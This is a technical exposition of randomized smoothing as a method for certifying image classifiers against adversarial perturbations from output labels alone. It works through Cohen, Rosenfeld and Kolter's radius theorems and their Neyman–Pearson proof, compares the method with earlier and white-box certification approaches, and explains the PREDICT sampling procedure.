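# Certifying a classifier from its output labels alone: randomized smoothing and the inference procedure it requires

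## Adversarial perturbations, certificates and the smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change the label a classifier gives it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an existing classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label. It then uses the label frequencies to compute a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can change the returned label. The calculation uses only the labels, so it works the same way for a small decision tree and a neural network with billions of parameters.

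Researchers developed randomized smoothing in response to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier fail. Given an image that a neural network labels correctly, an attacker can usually make the network mislabel it with a change that a person would not notice. In *SoK*, a survey of provable defences, Li, Xie and Li (2020) put the success rate of effective attacks on normally trained networks at almost 100%.

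### The attacker and the size of a perturbation

Work on provable defences usually assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and every trained parameter. After training, the attacker replaces an input $x$ by $x+\delta$, where the perturbation $\delta$ satisfies $\|\delta\| \le r$, and succeeds if the classifier then returns a wrong label. A proof that covers every such $\delta$ holds against any attacker who stays within the bound, however skilled, so the usefulness of the guarantee depends mostly on which changes the bound includes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can alter many pixel values by a lot, so this change may lie far outside the bound even though a person would still recognise the object.

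Three measures of perturbation size are common. All of them treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so one level on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale equals 1/255. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A perturbation of ℓ1 size 1 could turn a single value from black to white or move 255 values by one level each. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to 8 levels. If the input has only two coordinates, the perturbed inputs allowed around $x$ form a diamond under an ℓ1 bound,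 a circle under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞.

Radii in different norms are not comparable. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Raising every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.03, ℓ2 size 1.74 and ℓ1 size 96.

### Empirical defences and certificates

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks people have tried on it. The best-known example is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. It often helps a good deal, but a failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, because the attack may have missed it. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many published heuristic defences.

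A certificate is a proof, for one input and one radius, that no perturbation below that radius changes the label. A certification method is sound if it never issues a certificate when a perturbation below the radius does change the label. Randomized smoothing estimates label frequencies from random samples, so its certificates are sound except with a small probability $\alpha$ that the user fixes in advance, for instance 0.1%. A sound method can still fail to certify an input whose label is stable. Conservative methods sometimes do, while exact (or complete) methods always determine whether the label is stable within the radius.

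A model's robust accuracy therefore lies between the overestimate from attacks and the underestimate from conservative certificates, and the gap can be wide. In the survey's figures up to August 2022, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under strong attack was above 65%, while the best provable accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 was 40.06%. These two results came from different models, so the gap reflects differences in training as well as weakness in the proofs.

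A certificate proves that the label is constant within the certified radius, but the label may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every input "cat" has an unlimited certified radius at every input, even though it mislabels everything that isn't a cat. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius $r$, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least $r$. One of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers for ImageNet, a test set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, labelled about 67% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at ℓ2 radius 0.5. Roughly 18% of images were therefore labelled correctly but had no certificate of that size. Computing certified accuracy requires the true labels, which are unavailable when the classifier is in use.

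### Certificates from inside the network

Most other certificates come from analysing the network's weights. A typical network alternates linear operations with the ReLU, a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Exact solvers treat each ReLU as a switch that is either on or off. Once every switch is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check, but $n$ undecided switches allow up to $2^n$ combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Bound propagation avoids this search by starting from the range each pixel may take and computing, layer by layer, the range each neuron can take, up to the output scores. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the label cannot change.

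The ranges are safe but loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Then $y_1$, $y_2$ and their sum, $2x_1$, all lie between −2 and 2, but adding the ranges of $y_1$ and $y_2$ as if they were independent gives −4 to 4, twice the true width. These errors accumulate with depth. Tighter methods carry linear formulas in the original input from layer to layer, and the strongest tools add branch-and-bound. When the bounds are inconclusive, the tool splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases and bounds each one again. These methods depend on the architecture, because every kind of operation needs its own bounding rule.

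At the annual competition for such tools in July 2026, the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Many of the problems were small, though. The two vision transformers had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with no attacker present. Eighteen problems used a network with 138 million parameters, but some of these let the attacker change only a single pixel. Even on six networks trained to be easy to verify, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out at 1,000 seconds each. The best certified accuracy among the six was 66.04%, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, from a network with an ordinary accuracy of 83.54%.

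Memory is also a limit, because standard tools must hold the weights and the bounding coefficients on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds, but the per-neuron variables of branch-and-bound then filled the memory. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed bounds through all the layers of GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model with 124 million parameters, for tiny perturbations of the vectors that encode its input words. Their end-to-end bounds are weaker than a proof because they depend on an error term that was estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety.

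One white-box approach has scaled to very large models by designing the network around the certificate. If a network's output can never change by more than $K$ times the change in its input, dividing the top class's lead by a multiple of $K$ gives a safe radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image classifiers with one and two billion parameters entirely from operations that keep $K$ at 1. On ImageNet, its best model for small perturbations certified 41.2% of images at ℓ2 radius 36/255 (about 0.14), and a separate model certified 22.4% at radius 1. These certificates are deterministic and need no sampling. The survey's conclusion that only smoothing could certify anything on ImageNet was sound in 2022 but no longer holds. However, 22.4% is well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached at radius 1 in 2019, and the approach cannot certify a classifier that wasn't built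 this way.

### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing leaves the network closed and changes how the system answers. Call the original model the base classifier, $f$. All that matters about $f$ is that it turns an input into a label. The smoothed classifier, $g$, returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when random noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{Y}} \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

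Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each coordinate of the input with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. Under this noise, $p_A$ is the probability of the label $f$ returns most often, and $p_B$ is the probability of the second most frequent label. The certified radius $R$ depends only on $p_A$, $p_B$ and $\sigma$.

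If an input has only two coordinates, every possible input is a point on a plane, and we can colour each point by the label $f$ gives it. Suppose $x$ lies in a blue region with an irregular border, and we scatter a round cloud of dots around it, denser near the centre, with its spread set by $\sigma$. If 80% of the dots land on blue, 15% on red and 5% on green, then $p_A = 0.80$, $p_B = 0.15$ and $g(x)$ is blue. When $x$ moves a short way in any direction, the cloud moves with it. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so blue's share of the dots can fall by only a limited amount, and if its lead is large enough, $g$ still returns blue.

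The label of $f$ has no such protection. A thin red region may lie right beside $x$, so that a tiny step into it changes $f$'s label to red, while the region contains so few dots that the vote hardly changes. If $x$ itself lies in that region, $f(x)$ is red and $g(x)$ is blue. The certificate applies only to $g$, which is a different classifier from $f$.

In high dimensions, the noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random perturbation "drowns out" the small adversarial one. The smoothed classifier $g$ is deterministic because the probabilities that define it are fixed numbers. For a neural network, these probabilities can't be computed exactly,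 so the procedure estimates them by counting labels over many noisy copies of the input and abstains when the counts do not clearly establish a majority label.

### What label-only access buys, and its price

Li and colleagues note in their survey that certification by smoothing typically needs only the final label, so it applies to any classification model, but the model must then follow the matching inference procedure. Label-only access means that the certifier can submit an input and see the resulting label, but not scores, gradients or weights. A convolutional network, a transformer, a set of hand-written rules and a commercial model behind an API all allow this. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also allows $f$ to be random, so the same input may yield different labels on different calls. The attacker may know everything about the model, but the certifier needs only labels because the proof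 covers every classifier that could have produced the observed frequencies.

Whoever runs the model must answer each query with smoothing-based inference: sample the noise, query $f$ on the noisy copies, and return the majority label or abstain. If an operator certifies $g$ but serves the plain answers of $f$, the certificate does not cover the answers users receive. Voting also multiplies the computation needed for each answer and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Any classifier can be smoothed, but some gain very little. If $f$ labels noisy copies of an image inconsistently, $p_A$ is low, and the result is a small radius or an abstention.

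### From heuristic to theorem

According to Cohen and colleagues, Cao and Gong (2017) and Liu and colleagues (2018) proposed techniques similar to randomized smoothing as heuristic defences, without a proof. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee, in work published in 2019. They used inequalities from differential privacy, which limits how much a computation's output may reveal about any single record in its data. They called their method PixelDP because it treats pixels somewhat as differential privacy treats records. They proved an ℓ2 guarantee for Gaussian noise and an ℓ1 guarantee for Laplace noise, and trained the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Bai Li and colleagues (2018) used information theory to prove a larger ℓ2 radius from the same probabilities.

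Both guarantees were loose, meaning that the smoothed classifier was always robust beyond the stated radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a larger radius for Gaussian noise and showed that no method can certify any radius beyond that from the label probabilities alone.

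## Why label frequencies are enough to prove a radius

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues gives the certified radius as an explicit formula. Suppose that $f$ labels noisy copies of $x$ as $A$ with probability $p_A$, and that every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$, which is no larger than $p_A$. The theorem then guarantees that $g(x+\delta)=A$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

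$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below $t$. The inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, the variable falls below 1.28 about 90% of the time, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$. $\Phi^{-1}$ is zero at a probability of 0.5, negative below that, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

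If there are only two labels, $p_B=1-p_A$. Because the Gaussian curve is symmetric, $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A)=-\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and the formula simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This formula is also valid with more labels, because the runner-up's probability is at most $1-p_A$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is about $0.5\times1.28=0.64$.

For a fixed $p_A$, doubling the noise doubles the radius, although more noise usually lowers $p_A$. The radius is $0.25\sigma$ at $p_A=0.6$, $1.28\sigma$ at 0.9, $2.33\sigma$ at 0.99 and $3.09\sigma$ at 0.999. It grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1, because Gaussian noise can reach every part of the input space, so if $f$ returns $A$ with probability exactly 1, it must return $A$ almost everywhere. The certifier has to estimate $p_A$ from samples, but the theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place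 of $p_B$.

### The worst classifier that fits the vote

The proof is easiest with two labels. Let $X=x+\varepsilon$ be a noisy copy of the original input and $Y=x+\delta+\varepsilon$ a noisy copy of the input shifted by a fixed perturbation $\delta$. We know that $f$ labels $X$ as $A$ with probability $p_A$, and we have to show that it labels $Y$ as $A$ with probability above one half. Many classifiers have the same $p_A$, so we consider the one among them that is least likely to label $Y$ as $A$. If that classifier still labels $Y$ as $A$ with probability above one half, then so does $f$.

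A small example shows how to find it. Divide the input space into four cells, and suppose the noisy copies fall into them as follows:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of $x$ | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Copies of $x+\delta$ | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

If $p_A=0.7$, the worst classifier gives label $A$ to cells that hold at least 70% of the copies of $x$ and as few copies of $x+\delta$ as possible. Cells 1 and 2 hold 70% of the copies of $x$ and only 30% of the copies of $x+\delta$, which is the lowest share possible. Cells 1, 3 and 4 also hold 70% of the copies of $x$, but they hold 80% of the copies of $x+\delta$. We can find the worst classifier by computing the ratio of copies of $x+\delta$ to copies of $x$ in each cell (0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4) and assigning $A$ to the cells with the lowest ratios until they hold 70% of the copies of $x$.

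The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) proves that this recipe is optimal in general. Let $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ be the probability densities of $X$ and $Y$, and let $S$ be the set of points $z$ where $\mu_Y(z)/\mu_X(z)\le t$, for some threshold $t>0$. If $f$ labels $X$ as $A$ at least as often as $X$ lands in $S$, then $f$ also labels $Y$ as $A$ at least as often as $Y$ lands in $S$.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Write $h(z)$ for the probability that $f$ labels the point $z$ as $A$. Compared with a classifier that returns $A$ exactly on $S$, the classifier $f$ gains some probability outside $S$ and gives some up inside it:

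$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{P}(f(Y)=A)-\mathbb{P}(Y\in S)&=\int_{S^c}h\,\mu_Y-\int_S(1-h)\,\mu_Y\\&\ge t\left[\int_{S^c}h\,\mu_X-\int_S(1-h)\,\mu_X\right]\\&=t\left[\mathbb{P}(f(X)=A)-\mathbb{P}(X\in S)\right]\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because $\mu_Y$ is greater than $t\mu_X$ outside $S$ and at most $t\mu_X$ inside it. Any probability $f$ gains outside $S$ under $\mu_X$ therefore adds more than $t$ times as much under $\mu_Y$, and any probability it gives up inside $S$ removes at most $t$ times as much.

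Neyman and Pearson studied a different problem, how to tell which of two distributions a sample came from. Their lemma identifies the test that catches the most true cases for a given rate of false alarms. In smoothing, the two distributions are those of the noisy inputs centred at $x$ and at $x+\delta$, and $f$ receives a sample from one of them without being given its centre. The vote can change only to the extent that the labels of $f$ distinguish the two cases, and when the two distributions overlap heavily, even the best possible test distinguishes them poorly.

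### From the half-space to the radius

For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities has a simple form:

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The only part that varies with $z$ is $\delta^{T}(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The points with a low ratio therefore form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. To match the observed vote, the half-space must contain a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$:

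$$S=\{z:\ \delta^{T}(z-x)\le\sigma\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\}.$$

The boundary then lies at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. When the input moves by $\delta$, the cloud of noise moves straight towards the boundary, and its centre ends up $\|\delta\|$ closer. Measured in standard deviations, the remaining distance is $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma$, so the worst-case classifier labels $Y$ as $A$ with probability

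$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the lemma, the real $f$ labels $Y$ as $A$ at least this often. This lower bound is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|$ is less than the two-label radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the worst-case boundary is 0.64 away from $x$. A perturbation of size 0.4 is 0.8 standard deviations long, so $A$ keeps at least $\Phi(1.28-0.8)\approx0.685$ of the vote. This lower bound is 0.811 for a perturbation of size 0.2 and 0.533 for one of size 0.6. It drops below one half just past 0.64, so the certificate ends there.

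The number of input coordinates does not appear in the formula. The noise vector is far longer than the perturbation $\delta$, but its standard deviation along any one direction is only $\sigma$, and the proof compares the length of $\delta$ with $\sigma$. The components perpendicular to $\delta$ have the same distribution whether the noise is added to $x$ or to $x+\delta$, so they do not help distinguish the two cases.

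### What the proof needs from the classifier

The proof uses only the fact that $h(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. It does not assume that $f$ is continuous, that nearby inputs tend to share a label, or that $f$ is a neural network. The smoothness comes from the overlap between the two noise distributions, and the certifier knows that overlap exactly because the certifier chose the noise.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, reached the same bound without the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They treated certification as an optimisation problem over a family of functions known to include $f$, in which the task is to minimise the smoothed score at $x+\delta$ while keeping the score at $x$ equal to its observed value $p$. If the family contained only $f$ itself, the answer would be exact, but finding the worst perturbation would be computationally prohibitive.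 They used the family of all functions with values between 0 and 1, which is certain to contain $f$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which puts a price on departing from the observed score, then reduces the problem to a search over one number:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda p-\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\int\left(\lambda\mu_X(z)-\mu_Y(z)\right)_+dz\right\},$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. For Gaussian noise and perturbations of size up to $r$, the answer is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, the same as before. The integral is positive exactly where $\mu_Y/\mu_X<\lambda$, so the half-space appears here too.

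The proof also holds when $f$ is random, because every step still works if $h(z)$ is a fraction instead of 0 or 1. The probability $p_A$ then covers both the added noise and the randomness inside $f$. The proof does require $f$ to follow the same rule at both inputs, so the theorem does not cover a service that uses different labelling rules for different callers.

### More than two labels

With more labels, the proof applies the lemma twice. One application gives a lower bound on the vote for $A$ at $x+\delta$, using the half-space above. The other gives an upper bound on the vote for a rival label $B$. The worst case for $B$ is a half-space at the far end, in the direction of $\delta$, which holds a share $p_B$ of the copies of $x$ and which the moving cloud enters. Together,

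$$\mathbb{P}(f(Y)=A)\ge\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\mathbb{P}(f(Y)=B)\le\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

$A$ remains more likely than $B$ as long as the first bound exceeds the second. Setting the two bounds equal and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the full formula for $R$. The factor of one half appears because the perturbation can lower $A$'s probability and raise $B$'s at the same time.

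In the running example, suppose we also know that no rival label has more than 5% of the vote. The radius then rises from 0.64 to $0.25\times(1.28+1.64)\approx0.73$. At a perturbation of size 0.7, $A$ is guaranteed only about 45% of the vote, which is less than a majority, but it still wins because no rival can have more than about 40%.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two-probability radius can certify an input even when $A$ has less than half the vote. With $p_A=0.4$, $p_B=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.15, while the short formula gives no certificate. Such spread-out votes are more common at high noise levels. The statistical drawback is that the certifier must bound several probabilities from the same samples.

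### Why the same probabilities cannot prove more

The proof that this radius is the largest possible is Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues. For every perturbation longer than $R$, there is a base classifier that produces the observed probabilities at $x$ and whose smoothed label at $x+\delta$ is not $A$. (The theorem assumes $p_A+p_B\le1$, which costs nothing, because $1-p_A$ is always a valid bound on the runner-up.)

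With two labels, the half-space classifier from the proof is such a classifier. It returns $A$ on one side of a flat boundary and $B$ on the other, and it produces exactly the observed $p_A$. Once $x+\delta$ crosses the boundary, most noisy copies land on the $B$ side and the smoothed label changes. A certifier who knows only $p_A$ cannot rule out that this classifier is the model behind the API. With more labels, the classifier returns $A$ on one half-space, $B$ on the opposite one and other labels in between.

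The boundary can face any direction, so the label probabilities alone cannot certify any perturbation longer than $R$. The perturbations they can certify therefore form exactly an ℓ2 ball, and this region cannot be extended in any direction. Any larger guarantee needs further information about $f$, such as additional statistics of its labels under noise.

For a two-label linear classifier, the radius is also exact in a stronger sense. Let $f(x)=\operatorname{sign}(w^{T}x+b)$, which splits the input space with a single flat boundary. More than half of the noise around $x$ always falls on the same side as $x$, so $g$ and $f$ give the same label everywhere. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $d=|w^{T}x+b|/\|w\|$, and the probability that a noisy copy stays on the same side is $p_A=\Phi(d/\sigma)$. Putting this into the formula gives

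$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\right)=d.$$

The certified radius equals the true distance $d$ at every noise level. If $d=0.64$, then $p_A$ is about 0.995 at $\sigma=0.25$, 0.90 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.74 at $\sigma=1$, and the radius is 0.64 each time.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can fall far short of the true one. Cohen and colleagues built an extreme case with a single input coordinate. Let $f$ return $B$ on a short interval centred on zero and $A$ everywhere else, with $\sigma=1$. If the interval runs from −0.613 to 0.613, about 46% of the noisy copies of $x=0$ land in it, so the certified radius at zero is only 0.1. But $B$'s share is largest at zero, because moving $x$ in either direction puts fewer noisy copies in the interval. $A$ therefore wins the vote everywhere, and the true radius is infinite. By changing the width of the interval,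 they could make the certified radius as small as they liked. $B$ would have the same 46% share if its region lay entirely on one side of $x$, where a small step could change the result, so the certificate must cover that case too.

### The same theorem as a limit on how fast votes change

A function is $K$-Lipschitz if its value can change by at most $K$ times the distance moved. Let $p_c(x)$ be the smoothed score of label $c$, meaning the probability that $f$ returns $c$ on a noisy copy of $x$. Theorem 1 follows from a more general fact, which is that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz:

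$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x+\delta))-\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))\right|\le\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

Two groups published this form independently in 2019. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi derived it from the Neyman–Pearson argument for Gaussians. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues gave a different, shorter proof of Cohen and colleagues' guarantee by treating it as a Lipschitz property.

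The limit of $1/\sigma$ comes from how steeply a smoothed score can fall. Among all functions with a smoothed score of $p$ at $x$, a half-space gives the steepest slope there, $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density. Converting the score with $\Phi^{-1}$ divides this slope by $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, which leaves $1/\sigma$ for every $p$.

On the converted scale, a perturbation $\delta$ can lower the score of $A$ by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ and raise the score of $B$ by at most the same amount. The lead of $A$ over $B$, initially $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$, therefore shrinks by at most $2\|\delta\|/\sigma$ and stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|<R$.

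The conversion matters because the same perturbation can change raw vote shares by very different amounts. With $\sigma=0.5$, a perturbation of size 0.4 can lower a 90% share to 68.5%, but a 99.9% share only to 98.9%. On the converted scale, both fall by at most 0.8. A Lipschitz limit on the raw share would have to assume the steepest possible slope, $0.4/\sigma$, at every point. In the running example, it would give a radius of only 0.50, and even a unanimous vote would certify at most $1.25\sigma$.

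### How much the earlier bounds gave away

The two earlier guarantees start from the same label probabilities and the same noise, so the difference in radius comes entirely from the mathematics. Lecuyer and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), used a standard inequality about Gaussian noise from differential privacy. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

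$$\mathbb{P}(f(X)=A)\le e^{\beta}\,\mathbb{P}(f(Y)=A)+\gamma,\qquad\gamma=1.25\exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\beta^2}{2\|\delta\|^2}\right).$$

The same inequality with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged limits how much probability a rival label can gain. Together, the two inequalities guarantee that $A$ remains more probable than any rival if $p_A>e^{2\beta}p_B+\gamma(1+e^{\beta})$. The certified radius is the largest $\|\delta\|$ for which some $\beta$ satisfies this condition.

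Bai Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced this inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which has an adjustable order $a>1$. For the two clouds of noise it equals $a\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Running both clouds through $f$ cannot increase the divergence, so the label frequencies at $x$ and $x+\delta$ are at least as close together as the clouds. They then worked out how large the divergence must be before the most frequent label can change. The resulting radius is

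$$\sup_{a>1}\sqrt{-\frac{2\sigma^2}{a}\log\left(1-p_A-p_B+2\left(\frac{p_A^{1-a}+p_B^{1-a}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-a}}\right)}.$$

The table gives the radii from all three formulas as multiples of $\sigma$, with $p_B=1-p_A$.

| $p_A$ | Differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Neyman–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
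| 0.999 | 0.57 | 2.58 | 3.09 |

In the running example, the differential-privacy radius is 0.20, the Rényi radius is 0.52 and the Neyman–Pearson radius is 0.64. The differential-privacy radius never exceeds about $0.57\sigma$, because the inequality holds only for $\beta$ up to 1. The Rényi radius keeps growing as the vote becomes more lopsided, and it reaches about 80% of the Neyman–Pearson radius in every row. Both earlier methods reduce the relation between the two clouds to one or two numbers before using the labels. The Neyman–Pearson argument uses the density ratio at every point, so it loses no information about that relation.

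### How close the radius comes on a real network

Theorem 2 rules out a better formula for an unknown $f$, but a trained network is not a half-space, and its smoothed version may be stable well beyond $R$. Cohen and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet classifier with $\sigma=0.25$. For each image that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly and certified at some radius $R$, they used projected gradient descent to search for a perturbation that changed the label. This attack repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed ball. They ran 20 steps, averaging over 1,000 noise samples at each. Unlike the certificate, the attack needs access to the network's gradients.

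The attack succeeded on 17% of the images within $1.5R$ and on 53% within $2R$, so for about half of the images the certified radius was at least half of the true one. The attack's failure on the other 47% doesn't prove that their true radii are larger than $2R$, because it may have missed some harmful perturbations. Some of the gap between the certified and true radii also comes from sampling, since the test used a cautious estimate of $p_A$, which made the certified radii smaller than the exact probabilities would allow.

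The attack was also weaker than it could have been. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that it maximised the wrong quantity, the network's average loss over the noisy copies, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A few copies can dominate an average of logarithms. With two labels, for example, one perturbation might lower the correct label's probability to $10^{-10}$ on a tenth of the copies and leave it near 1 on the rest. The average loss is about 2.3, but the correct label still wins 90% of the vote. Another perturbation that lowers the probability to 0.45 on every copy has an average loss of only 0.8, yet it flips every vote. Salman and colleagues proposed averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which targets the smoothed classifier directly. The second perturbation then scores higher. The 17% and 53% are therefore minimum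 figures, and a better attack might show that the certificates are closer to the true radii.

Delattre and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to the smoothness of real networks. The worst-case half-space classifier switches labels abruptly at its boundary, whereas the scores of a network trained on noisy images change more gradually. For a 110-layer network, they estimated the Lipschitz constant near CIFAR-10 images, which bounds how fast the scores can change there. The estimate fell from 235 with ordinary training to 19 with training noise of 0.5, and to 3.8 with training noise of 1.0. If the scores of $f$ have a known Lipschitz constant, the smoothed score on the converted scale changes at a rate below $1/\sigma$, and the radius grows. The gain is largest when the vote is close and fades as $p_A$ approaches 1.

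In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the adjusted radii came closer to the accuracy they measured under attack. They used ordinary projected gradient descent instead of an attack designed for smoothed classifiers, so the measured accuracy was probably somewhat too high and the gap somewhat too wide. The adjusted radii are not certificates because they rely on Lipschitz constants estimated by a search, which could be too low. The simplest provable upper bound, which multiplies the constants of all the layers, was almost ten billion for the network whose estimate was 19. The adjustment also requires the network's scores, which are unavailable to a certifier with label-only access.

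## How the vote is sampled and the radius computed

The radius formula needs $p_A$, the probability that $f$ returns $A$ when noise is added to $x$. This probability has a simple formula for a linear classifier, but it can't be computed exactly for a neural network. With label-only access, each query reveals the label at only one point. A grid search is infeasible, because even ten values per coordinate would require $10^{150{,}528}$ queries for one ImageNet image.

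Sampling avoids this problem. $f$ labels each noisy copy of $x$ as $A$ with probability $p_A$, so the number of $A$ labels among $n$ independent copies follows the binomial distribution $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p_A)$, whatever $f$ is and however many coordinates the input has. If $p_A$ is 0.9 and the certifier draws 100,000 copies, the observed share of $A$ labels is typically within about 0.001 of $p_A$. But every statement about $g$ now holds only with high probability.

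Cohen and colleagues gave two sampling algorithms. PREDICT returns the label of $g$, and CERTIFY returns a label together with a certified radius. Either may abstain, and both require the user to fix the noise level $\sigma$, the number of copies $n$ and the failure probability $\alpha$ before sampling.

### PREDICT: the label alone

PREDICT draws $n$ noise vectors, adds each one to $x$, runs $f$ on the $n$ noisy copies and counts the labels. Call the largest count $n_A$ and the second largest $n_B$. PREDICT then ignores all the other votes and computes how often a fair coin, tossed $n_A+n_B$ times, would give a split at least as uneven as this one. When $n_A>n_B$, that probability is

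$$2\,\mathbb{P}\left(\mathrm{Bin}\left(n_A+n_B,\tfrac12\right)\ge n_A\right).$$

The p-value is two-sided because it counts a lead for either label. If it is at most $\alpha$, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains.

In the notes to their published code, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter give 510 votes against 490 as an example of a close vote. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 55% of the time, so PREDICT abstains. At $\alpha=0.001$ and with only two labels, PREDICT returns the top label if it gets at least 67 votes out of 100, 553 out of 1,000 or about 51.7% of 10,000. With more labels, the top label doesn't need a majority. If $A$ gets 300 votes out of 1,000, $B$ gets 200 and the other 500 are spread thinly over many labels, the test compares 300 with 200. The p-value is about 0.00001, so PREDICT returns $A$.

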